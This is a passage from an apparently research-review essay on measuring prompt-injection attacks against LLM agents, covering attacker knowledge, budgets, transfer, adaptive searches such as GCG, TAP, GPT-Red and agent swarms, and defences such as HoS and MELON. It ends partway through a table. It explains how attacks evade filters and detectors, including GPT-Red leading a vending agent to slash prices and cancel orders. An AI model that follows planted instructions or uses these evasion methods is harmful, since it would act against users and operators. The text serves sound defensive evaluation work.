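Hofer and colleagues varied the attacker's access to the model and knowledge of the user's task. In each of AgentDojo's four domains, they paired five user tasks with four attacker goals, which gave 80 pairs in total. They attacked agents based on Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B and GPT-5. Every attacker knew the prompt templates and the tool schemas, which specify each tool's name and arguments.

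The attacker with access to the model's weights used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which places 30 adjustable tokens around the attacker's goal and changes them over 800 steps to make the model more likely to say it will comply. The attacker calculates the gradient from the weights and uses it to choose which changes to try. The resulting text is mostly gibberish.

The attacker that could only query the agent used Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes several injections and another scores the agent's response to each from 1 to 10. The search then continues from the highest-scoring injections. The injections are readable and often imitate an authority or a document that the agent would expect to find.

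Each method had two versions. In one, the attacker knew the exact user task and the state of the environment, including file names. In the other, it knew neither and had to write a single text for many tasks, practising on 18 pairs from three domains. Hofer and colleagues ran each search four times and tested each resulting text six times. They also ran TAP with a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, as the writer.

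| Target | Attack | ASR, task known | ASR, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | TAP, GPT-5 as writer | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | TAP, GPT-5-mini as writer | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | GCG texts from open models | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| GPT-5 | TAP, GPT-5 as writer | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | TAP, GPT-5-mini as writer | 2.8% | 0.4% |

Hofer and colleagues could test Gemma3-4B only with GCG, because no available server supported its tool calls. Gemma3-4B had a lower attack success rate than Qwen3-4B but also completed fewer legitimate tasks, so the lower rate may partly reflect limited ability.

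With GPT-5 as the writer, the attacker with queries succeeded almost twice as often against Qwen3-4B as the attacker with weights. Anyone who has the weights can also run TAP, so public weights don't make an agent safer. The result suggests that GCG made poor use of the weights. In a further test on two domains, Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones and changed nothing else. The ASR was about 33% with random suggestions and 25% with the gradient's. The gradient evidently added little, though a better method might get more out of it.

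How much the attacker gained from knowing the user's task depended on which model wrote the attack. Knowing the task made almost no difference to GPT-5, but without it GPT-5-mini's ASR against Qwen3-4B fell from 36.6% to 10.7%. Writing one text that works in many situations is harder than writing for a single situation, and the weaker model often failed to do it. Part of the gap may also come from refusals, because GPT-5-mini refused to write attacks more often than GPT-5 did. A tester who uses a weak or reluctant model to write attacks could therefore conclude that hiding the user's task protects the agent, even though it would barely hinder a stronger attacker.

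Hofer and colleagues also report the share of pairs in which at least one of the four searches led to a success. Against GPT-5, with GPT-5 as the writer, the share was about 14% for the attacker who knew the task and 30% for the one who didn't. An attacker who knows the task could have used the general text, so the risk from that attacker is at least 30% too. The searches aimed at a single task succeeded on fewer pairs but more reliably.

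The 30% reflects up to 24 runs of the agent per pair, because each of the four texts had six tries. It is not an ASR@4 with one run per attempt, since four runs with an average ASR of 4.7% could break at most 18.8% of pairs.

An attacker who doesn't know the agent's exact task may still know what kind of work it does. The attackers who wrote general texts had practised on mail, banking and chat tasks, but not on travel. On Qwen3-4B, TAP did almost as well in travel as elsewhere, but on GPT-5 its ASR there was 0%. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the GPT-5 attack had adapted too closely to the practice domains. Travel may also be harder to attack in general, since a plain instruction almost never worked there on Qwen3-4B.

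TAP's feedback was a score from 1 to 10, produced by a model that was given only the agent's first response and gave credit for apparent intent. When this model predicted success, the attack succeeded in only 52.3% of cases on Qwen3-4B and 29.4% on GPT-5. An attacker who could check whether the money had arrived would have had a rarer but more reliable signal. Hofer and colleagues think a more accurate scoring model could make TAP substantially more effective.

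### Practising on a substitute model

An attacker who can't query the target may practise on another model and hope the attack transfers. To test this, Hofer and colleagues took GCG texts written for Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. They used 20 pairs for which the texts had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B, a selection that favours the attacker.

| Model | ASR, text for one task | ASR, text for many tasks |
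|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The texts kept much of their effect on larger Qwen models but lost nearly all of it on models from other companies. Knowing which family of models an agent uses could therefore help an attacker choose a model to practise on. A stranger who correctly guesses that the office assistant runs on a large Qwen model could prepare on a small one without emailing the firm.

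The transfer test covered only GCG texts from one source model. Readable injections like those TAP writes may transfer better, since they depend less on how a particular model responds to odd token strings. Newer models have also overtaken all of these models, and Hofer and colleagues leave open whether the gap will persist as open models catch up.

### Knowing names and knowing tools

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tested the effect of a much smaller piece of knowledge, the names of the model and the user. They attacked a banking agent based on GPT-4o with a planted message that asked it to email out the user's personal data. They varied how the message addressed the model and how it named the user as its supposed sender, comparing correct names, wrong names and generic terms.

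| What the message contains | ASR |
|---|---|
| No names | 12.69% |
| Wrong user name | 11.1% |
| Wrong model name | 11.1% |
| Correct user name | 15.8% |
| Correct model name | 14.25% |
| Both names correct | 16.79% |

Taken at face value, the figures imply that an attacker should guess the user's name if the chance of being right is above about one in three, since a correct name adds 3.1 percentage points and a wrong one subtracts 1.6. For the model's name, the gain and the loss are about equal, so the guess needs to be right about half the time. The office manager's name is probably on the firm's website, but the attacker may have to guess the model's name.

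However, the effects are too small to rely on. The main experiment had 64 pairings of a user task with an attack. If the comparison of names tested each of these pairings once, the 4.1-point gain from knowing both names is two or three extra successes, which could easily be chance.

Knowledge of the tool list could matter more, but evidence is missing. Hofer and colleagues gave the schemas to every attacker, and neither Ma and colleagues nor Damianakis and Psounis varied this knowledge on its own. An experiment to test this could use the same search, feedback and budget for three attackers. One would have the exact tool list, one would know only that the assistant handles mail and payments, and one would have a wrong list.

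Knowing which tools the agent has may help an attacker only modestly. The agent's input already contains the tool descriptions, so an attacker can describe the desired outcome and leave the agent to find the right tool. Hofer and colleagues make a similar point to explain why some attacks work across tasks. But an attacker who doesn't know that a payment tool exists may never think of asking for a payment, and a benchmark that supplies the attacker's goal would hide this disadvantage.

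### How much knowledge to assume

Hofer and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle to justify giving every attacker the system's design. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For agents, this means assuming the attacker has the system prompt and tool list and understands the defences.

One argument for the assumption is that such information is hard to keep secret. The former contractor already has it, and a subscriber to a commercial assistant may be able to discover much of it by experimenting. AutoDojo succeeded against a filter without any information about it, which suggests that secrecy may also protect less than developers hope. Extra knowledge can't weaken the best attack, so a system that withstands every attack by a fully informed opponent also withstands less informed opponents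 with the same scope and budget.

Damianakis and Psounis give a practical reason for generous assumptions about the attacker. As models improve, weak attackers fail so often that their results no longer show where the remaining weaknesses are. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 4.1% of 97 scenarios. The best single strategy in their comparison succeeded in only 6.2%, even though the attacker knew the user's task and had hundreds of attempts. If the attacker had not known the task, there might have been almost no successful attacks to compare.

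They also state the main objection, that a real attacker rarely knows the target deployment and that each failed attempt risks detection. Their figures therefore favour the attacker and don't estimate the risk in ordinary use. Alizadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacker knows more than is typical in production. In a study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, attackers could see a defence's internal scores and the agent's reasoning. Ma and colleagues regard such tests as showing whether someone can break a defence in principle, and their own as closer to what an ordinary attacker could do.

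An agent also differs from a cipher in that it has no obvious equivalent of a key, which a cipher's owner can keep secret and replace if it leaks. The closest may be the user's current request, which changes from day to day and which outsiders seldom see. Kerckhoffs's principle supports giving the attacker the system prompt and the tool schemas, but it doesn't settle whether the attacker should know that request, so Hofer and colleagues were right to test that separately.

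How much the attacker should be assumed to see depends on the claim being tested. A company that says its assistant resists instructions in emails should test it against someone like the contractor, because a result that depends on secrecy could fail as soon as one employee leaves. A firm that wants to know how often strangers will succeed needs to test an attacker who sees only what a stranger would, since the contractor's ASR could be high even if strangers rarely succeed. Testing both attackers with the same scope and budget would also show how much protection the firm gets from keeping its system prompt and tools secret.

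## What the attacker can spend

The persistent stranger has the same scope and visibility as the stranger but may send the office assistant 100 emails instead of one. An attacker can also spend money and time. Someone with more resources might subscribe to the same assistant, practise on it for a week, and then send the firm a single email.

### Units of budget

| Unit | What it stands for | Example for the office assistant |
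|---|---|---|
| Live attempts | Exposure, since each attempt may do harm or raise an alarm | Emails sent to the firm |
| Rehearsal queries | Access to a copy of the target, or to something like it | Test runs on the attacker's own subscription |
| Conversation turns | Time with an agent that remembers the exchange | An employee's messages in one chat |
| Altered tool outputs | How much of one run the attacker can tamper with | Poisoned emails in one morning's mail |
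| Computation | Hardware and the time it runs | GPU-hours spent searching for a text |
| Money | Whatever the attacker can buy | Fees for an attacker model |
| Expert hours | Skilled people's time | A specialist writing emails by hand |

The budget for altered tool outputs limits how many places within their scope the attacker may change in one run, so it is distinct from the scope itself. Turns are also distinct from attempts. A second message in the same chat is another turn in the same attempt, and the agent can still see the first message. *AgentLAB*, a benchmark with 644 test cases, covers attacks that use many turns to reach goals that a single turn could not.

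These units don't convert to one another at a fixed rate. *SecPO* (2026) describes a way of training models to resist injections and reports how many queries and dollars successful attacks on Qwen3.6-27B took before and after the training. The mean number of queries about doubled, from 109 to 227, but the mean cost rose almost sixfold, from $5.92 to $34.90, as the cost per query went from about 5 cents to 15. These means leave out failed searches, which an attacker also has to pay for and which became far more common after the training.

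An attempt can also take much more computation with one attack method than with another. On the same two GPUs, Damianakis and Psounis could make about 100 attempts per minute with AutoPI but only about 2 with PIMiner, a rival system. They therefore also compared attacks at equal computation, measured by the number of tokens the model servers generated. The word "query" can be ambiguous too. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tracks runs of the target, calls to the attacker's models, time and money separately, and its checklist warns against describing a five-round search as one query.

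One proposed common unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that FLOPs put every part of an attack on one scale, and that a tester can convert them into GPU-hours or dollars. *Fair ASR* (2026) objects that a single total combines resources that have different practical limits, and that outsiders usually can't calculate the FLOPs used by a closed model. It instead compares attacks that make the same number of calls to the target.

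Whether computation or the number of live attempts is the better unit for an attacker's budget depends on which one the attacker is short of. Someone attacking a model on their own computers can query it for as long as they can pay for the electricity, so computation is a good measure. A stranger who repeatedly messages a firm's agent may have plenty of computing power but lose access once the firm blocks them, so the number of live attempts matters more.

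### Fixed and marginal cost

An attacker pays some costs once, to build the attack, and others each time they use it. If building the attack costs F and each use costs c, then n uses cost F + nc in total, or F/n + c per use. An attacker with thousands of targets can therefore pay much less per target than an attacker with only one.

Damianakis and Psounis estimated that CtH, an attack that first trains a model to write injections, took 78 GPU-hours to train. Spread over the 99,000 attempts in their tests, the training added 2.8 GPU-seconds to the 1.8 that each attempt took to run. Over only 100 attempts, it would have added about 47 GPU-minutes to each. However, CtH's trained attacker is publicly available, so anyone who downloads it needs only the compute to run it.

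PIMiner also has a training phase, in which it builds a library of attack strategies. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) puts the cash cost of this phase at about $20. That excludes the attacker model's calls, worth about $115, which a subscription covered. After training, PIMiner needs at most ten queries to the target per case.

An attacker can also reach many victims with one planted text at no extra cost. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studies agents that trade shares after reading a news feed. Writing and posting one false item costs almost nothing, and every agent that reads the feed may act on it. In a simulation on past market data, one item caused each agent to place about $16,000 in orders. One attempt on a public page can therefore do much more damage than one email, even if both have the same ASR.

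GPT-Red is at the other extreme, requiring a very large amount of computation up front. Wallace and colleagues trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied set of defender models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their task. The training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then spread this computation over many uses, including generating attacks to train GPT-5.6 and testing several models.

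In a replica of a public red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The comparison doesn't control for budget, because people spend hours while GPT-Red uses queries and computation. Still, the result shows why a developer with many models to test might pay the fixed cost of an automated red-teamer.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so an outsider would have to pay for something similar. The investment can also lose value. On the same contest's scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, which had learned from its attacks. OpenAI made a similar investment in jailbreaks, reporting in its GPT-5.6 system card that it spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal ones. These work for many different requests, so they take little effort to reuse.

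### Rehearsals and live attempts

Suppose two attackers can each query the office assistant 200 times. One subscribes to the same product, tries 200 texts on their own copy, and sends the firm the one that worked. The other sends all 200 texts to the firm by email. The firm has far more chances to notice and block the second attacker, because it receives 200 suspicious emails instead of one.

An attacker who makes 200 live attempts needs only one to work, while an attacker who rehearses first needs the winning text to work again on the real system. Suppose the search finds a working text in 30% of scenarios, and such texts work again two times out of three. The rehearsed attacker's single live email would then succeed in 20% of scenarios. The attacker with 200 live attempts would succeed in 30%, but only if nobody intervened.

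The two-thirds figure is realistic for an exact copy. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) replayed 62 successful attacks by language models on other language models, three times each on every target. The replays succeeded in 67.2% of trials on the original target but only 11.8% on other models. Each replay included every text the attacker had tried up to its first success, so sending only the last one might work less often.

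How well attacks transferred also depended on the direction, so developing an attack on a model other than the target may help a great deal or hardly at all. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, whereas attacks developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

An attacker can do better by practising on an easier model than on the target itself. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence (HoS) that reduces how much attention parts of a model give to untrusted text. They trained each attacker with a method called RL-Hammer for roughly 99,000 practice runs, then tested one text per goal. Against GPT-OSS-20B with HoS, the attacker that had practised on this protected model succeeded in 3% of cases. An attacker that had practised on the same model with a different defence, SecAlign++, succeeded in 10%. Shilov and colleagues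 suggest that the first attacker succeeded too rarely during practice to learn much.

GPT-Red has also attacked a real system, a vending machine business in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent that sets prices and takes orders. Wallace and colleagues first gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a close simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The search for an attack would have set off few alarms because it took place in the simulation.

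A paper that reports a budget of "200 queries" therefore needs to specify what the attacker is querying. For the subscriber, the budget would be "200 queries to a copy, then one live attempt". Reporting only the ASR for the live attempt would leave out the rehearsal.

### One round and fifteen

Jain and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from trying again. They wrote 21 scenarios, such as assessing a vendor or drafting replies to support tickets, in which the attacker controls part of the input. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself, five times per scenario, for 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier texts, the defender's answers and the result of each check. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds, so each round was a separate attempt.

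To get success rates for smaller budgets, they scored the same contests as if they had ended earlier.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have found almost nothing. The difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 at 15 rounds could easily be due to chance, but Gemini was clearly weaker than Opus.

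The extra rounds helped because the attacker could learn from them. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers given 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and none when they could not. Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern with a different attacker, which succeeded more often when it revised its text after each query than when it made the same number of independent queries.

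Jain and colleagues also tested defenders that remembered earlier rounds. Opus, as the attacker, succeeded 57.4% of the time against defenders that started afresh and 31.5% against those with a memory. When told that the conversation was continuing, it succeeded only 14.8% of the time. In these scenarios, 15 turns in one conversation helped the attacker much less than 15 fresh attempts. Long conversations may still help with goals that take several steps, which *AgentLAB* tests.

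The defenders in this benchmark had no tools. They produced written decisions, and a program checked these for forbidden content, so the success rates don't show how often an agent would carry out a harmful action. The rates also depend on the check used, since a broader check counted 152 successes instead of 108.

### A comparison at equal computation

Shilov and colleagues compared defences by giving the attacker the same amount of computation against each one. The attacker had the model's weights and searched for 120 tokens to add to the injection, with a limit of 10^17 FLOPs for each pair of user task and attacker goal. They tested GPT-OSS-20B without a defence, with SecAlign++, and with HoS, using 100 pairs from AgentDojo and 100 goals from InjecAgent, another injection benchmark. For each version, they recorded how much computation the attack needed to succeed in half the cases.

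| Benchmark | No defence or SecAlign++ | HoS | Increase with HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 × 10^16 | about 6 × 10^16 | 2.6–2.7 times |
| InjecAgent | 0.85–0.95 × 10^16 | 3.0 × 10^16 | 3.2–3.6 times |

At the full 10^17 FLOPs, the attack succeeded on InjecAgent in 95% of cases without a defence, 100% with SecAlign++ and 90% with HoS. The threefold increase in the compute needed is more informative than these success rates, which alone would make HoS seem to hardly matter. However, an attacker with three times the budget can cancel out that increase. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) recommends judging defences this way, by how slowly the attack's success rate rises as the budget grows.

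Attacks given equal computation can differ in strength. With the same budget on AgentDojo, an older attack succeeded in 55% of cases without a defence and 71% with SecAlign++, which makes the defence look harmful. A newer attack succeeded in 82% of cases without the defence and 83% with it.

Developing the newer attack also took compute that the limit per pair leaves out. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 versions of the attack, and each version was run on six practice cases protected by HoS, with up to 10^17 FLOPs per case. That is up to 3 × 10^19 FLOPs, not counting the compute used by GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Spread over the 200 test cases with HoS, it adds as much as 1.5 × 10^17 FLOPs per case, which is more than the stated budget. An attacker who reused the method thousands of times could ignore this extra compute.

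An equal compute limit is a poor basis for comparing the robustness of models of different sizes. Llama-3.3-70B uses about 70 billion parameters to process each token, compared with about 3 billion for GPT-OSS-20B, so the same number of FLOPs allows far fewer tries against Llama. Shilov and colleagues raised the limit fiftyfold for Llama and could then run only 20 cases. At an equal limit, Llama could have looked more robust only because each try takes more computation.

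### Google DeepMind's agent swarm

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a larger query budget and varies the model that makes the queries. The study has 100 artificial scenarios. Each gives the agent tools from two unrelated fields and a user request that needs tools from only one. The attacker tries to make the agent carry out a specific call to a tool from the other field. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record blood pressure readings.

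These target actions are harmless by design. A model may refuse to steal data because it recognises theft, even though it would follow other planted instructions. A harmless goal tests whether the model follows planted instructions at all, and attackers can sometimes build a harmful act out of harmless steps. But the results may overstate how often the same agent would make a fraudulent payment.

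The attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each agent can test up to 20 texts per scenario, for a total of 320 queries. After each query, the agent receives a score and sees how the defender responded. Choosing the right tool earns partial credit, but success also requires almost exactly the right arguments. A real attacker would rarely get such detailed feedback. The agents can also read the best texts found so far and leave notes for one another.

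With Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker model, the defenders resisted the following shares of scenarios.

| Defender | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Argon failed in 13 scenarios at first and in 34 when the number of queries was roughly doubled. The three open-weight models had failed in almost every scenario by 150 queries, so a tester would need to allow fewer queries to tell them apart. A scenario counted as broken once one query succeeded, so the table doesn't show how often the successful text would work again in a live attempt.

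Kurakin and colleagues ran the Gemini models without Google's safety classifiers and other external defences, so the results in the table are for the models alone, not Google's products. They also ran a small test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios and GLM-5.3 as the attacker. The swarm method broke 6 scenarios within 25 queries, and an older automated attack broke 2. The scenarios, attacker and budget also differed from those used for the table, so we can't tell from this test how much the defences helped.

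The defender's reasoning was hidden in these tests. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, making that reasoning visible lowered resistance at 150 queries from 73% to 61% for Gemini 3.8 Flash as the defender and from 100% to 92% for Argon. The two older Gemini models lost two points each. Differences that small mean little, because elsewhere in the study two results for what appears to be the same set-up are 11% and 17%.

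### Attacker capability

Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test with four Gemini models as attackers. The table gives the share of scenarios each defender resisted across 150 queries, with one column per attacker.

| Defender | 3.6 Flash attacks | 3.7 Flash attacks | 3.8 Flash attacks | 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
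| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Mean | 42.1% | 42.1% | 38.7% | 23.1% |

Every column has the same scope, feedback and number of queries, but Argon achieved much more with its queries than the other attackers did. A tester who attacked with any of the Flash models would have given Argon a perfect score as a defender. Attacker capability is therefore a separate axis, and a result reported without the attacker model is incomplete, even with an exact budget. Hofer and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as attack writers also supports this conclusion.

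A newer model isn't always a better attacker, since 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash have the same mean. Kurakin and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that Argon was quicker to concentrate on promising approaches and better at making the planted request look like a necessary part of the user's task. They also suggest that models that are good at prompt injection tend to be good at other kinds of hacking, but the evidence for this is thin. Argon scored highest of the five attackers they compared on a software exploitation test, at 87.4%. But GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%, was no better at breaking Argon than Kimi K3, which scored 32.2%.

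A good attacker needs more than general ability. In 15-round contests run by Jain and colleagues, Opus succeeded as the attacker in 16.8%, Gemini in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. In one scenario, the attacker tried to get a rejected paper accepted by forging reviewers' scores. Against Gemini, a Gemini attacker won 15 of 20 contests and Opus won 11, but GPT-5.4 won none. GPT-5.4 is a strong model, so it may have lacked willingness rather than skill. Jain and colleagues note that refusals by attacker models limit what their benchmark can find.

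The software around the attacker model also matters. Jain and colleagues held a competition in which every attacker and defender used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and entrants wrote only the harness. Success rates for the attackers' harnesses still differed by up to 23.3 percentage points.

One objection is that money can buy capability, since stronger models usually cost more per query. Kurakin and colleagues kept the number of queries equal, not the cost. With the same money, a Flash attacker might have afforded many more queries and closed some of the gap. Testing attackers at equal queries and again at equal cost would show how much of Argon's advantage remains. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), a study of jailbreaks, ran the equal-query test, giving its main attack methods 24 or 25 attempts each. It ranked attacker models by their scores on MMLU-Pro,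 a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

### Whether stored strategies count as budget

Each team in the swarm starts with a strategy from a store of descriptions and examples that worked before. Kurakin and colleagues filled the store in advance by repeatedly attacking an older Gemini model, then tested its effect with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the defender throughout. The left column below lists the attacking models, and the figures are again the share of scenarios resisted over 150 queries. The 73% and 34% match those attackers' results in the previous table.

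| Attacker | Store filled in advance, then fixed | Store empty throughout | Store empty at first, then updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 91% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 35% | 5% |

The filled store raised the weaker attacker's success rate from 9% to 27% but made almost no difference to Argon. Letting the store grow during the test helped both attackers more. Argon then broke 95% of scenarios, perhaps because the new strategies came from attacks on the model it was facing.

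The limit of 320 queries per scenario leaves out the earlier runs that filled the store of strategies. An attacker without the store would have to make those queries again. This matters less if the store is published, because anyone could then use it without repeating them, and stored strategies are arguably comparable to the experience any professional attacker starts with. The earlier queries are still best reported as a one-time total, together with the model they were run on.

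The growing store is a clearer case, because its strategies come from queries to the target itself. By the hundredth scenario, the attacker may have made up to 99 × 320 = 31,680 earlier queries to the same model, so calling this a budget of 150 queries would be misleading. The 5% measures resistance to someone who attacks one model repeatedly with many goals. For a newcomer using Argon with a single goal and 150 queries, the 35% is the closer figure.

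## The difference between a threat model and the attack used to test it

The persistent stranger may send the office assistant 100 emails, but the threat model doesn't specify what the emails contain. A tester has to choose the emails' text, or a program that writes it, and the measured ASR depends on that choice.

### Why a measured rate is a lower bound

The argument has three premises.

1. A threat model permits a set of attacks, namely everything an attacker with that scope, visibility and budget could do. The stranger's single email, for instance, could contain any text that the mail system accepts.
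2. A claim that an agent resists this attacker has to hold against the best permitted attack. Call that attack's success rate V.
3. A test runs only a few of the permitted attacks.

No tested attack can have a true success rate above V, the rate of the best attack in the whole set. Suppose a tester tries ten emails, and the most successful one gets the payment in 3% of scenarios. V is then at least 3%, but the test can't rule out that it is 60%. A test can therefore refute a claim of robustness by finding an attack that works, but it can't prove the claim, however many attacks fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an evaluation can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken.

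Even the lower bound holds only if the tested attacks stay within the threat model and the successes are genuine. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, an automated attacker earned a higher score when the target model was more likely to repeat a chosen phrase. It learned to write the phrase many times, which raised the score but revealed little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. The best of ten noisy results also tends to be too high, so a tester should run the winning text again before reporting its success rate.

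### When a stronger attacker scores lower

The inequality for wider scopes also holds for visibility and budget, because an attacker can ignore any extra. Suppose cells *a* and *b* have the same goal, scenarios and system under test, and the attacker in *b* has everything the attacker in *a* has and more. If m(a) is the rate measured in *a*, then, apart from sampling error,

m(a) ≤ V(a) ≤ V(b).

A rate measured with a weaker attacker is therefore also a lower bound on the rate for a stronger attacker, so the tester should report the higher of m(a) and m(b) for cell *b*. If m(b) is below m(a), the attack used in *b* was weak or the difference is noise.

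The gradient attack GCG fails this check, since it reaches 24.1% on Qwen3-4B while the query-only search TAP reaches 45.2%. The cell for an attacker with weights should therefore be "at least 45.2%". Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's poor result to unstable optimisation with a reasonable amount of computing. GCG used more GPU time than TAP, about 1.5 hours per task compared with 0.6, although TAP also used calls to GPT-5.

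A small design choice, where to place the adjustable tokens, also changed GCG's results considerably. In AgentDojo's workspace domain, GCG succeeded in about 14% of cases when its 30 adjustable tokens were split between the two sides of the attacker's goal, about 8% when they all came before the goal, and 3% when they all came after it. The attacker had the same access to the model in all three versions, so a tester who tried only the last would have reported about a fifth of the success rate of the split version.

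AutoDojo fails the same check. Its success rate against GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard filter fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when it also received the reasons for each failure and the filter's internal scores. Ma and colleagues explain that the model writing the injections concentrated on getting past the filter, and its injections became worse at directing the agent. An attacker with the extra information could ignore it, so 28.0% is also a lower bound on what that attacker can achieve. Ma and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so some of the fall may be noise.

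### Twelve defences under fixed and adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero. Their attacks all repeat the same loop of proposing some texts, scoring the results, selecting the most promising and updating the search. They used four versions of it:

- a gradient search that needs the model's weights;
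- a language model that reinforcement learning trains to write attacks;
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts;
- a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. The table shows the results of the evolutionary search against seven of the defences on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, alongside those of AgentDojo's fixed attack.

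| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeated request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
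| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any of the defences helped. PIGuard was the most robust defence on Gemini, but it cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

The fixed-attack and search columns have different budgets. The fixed attack is a single text, while the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and counted as successful if any one of them worked, so its rate is an ASR@800. Some of the increase therefore comes from making more attempts. On Gemini, however, the median successful search needed only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence.

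The other five defences did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injections, rose from 5% under the fixed attack to 96% under the search. Against two jailbreak defences, the trained attacker model succeeded in 98% of cases for RPO, a protective prompt, and 100% for Circuit Breakers, a training method. It also succeeded in every case against StruQ, another training method, and bypassed the detector Data Sentinel every time.

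Tests of the MELON defence show how much an attacker can gain from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear again. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search reached a 76% success rate without information about MELON. Given exact details of how MELON worked, it reached 95% by finding texts that made the agent act differently in the two runs.

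Even the search results were only lower bounds. On the 29 scenarios that both the search and the competition covered, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The people had more resources in total, since up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran once. But of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one also beat the search, with 75%, while the other two did worse.

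Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with ample resources. They don't count a defence as secure if an attacker can break it with a day on a GPU cluster. Their attack success rates therefore don't show what an attacker with a small budget could do.

### AutoDojo and a small query budget

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with six rounds of rewriting per attacker goal. They used 389 AgentDojo scenarios from the banking, Slack and travel domains. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini. Its "lower bound" column shows the higher of the two attack success rates.

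| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Lower bound | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
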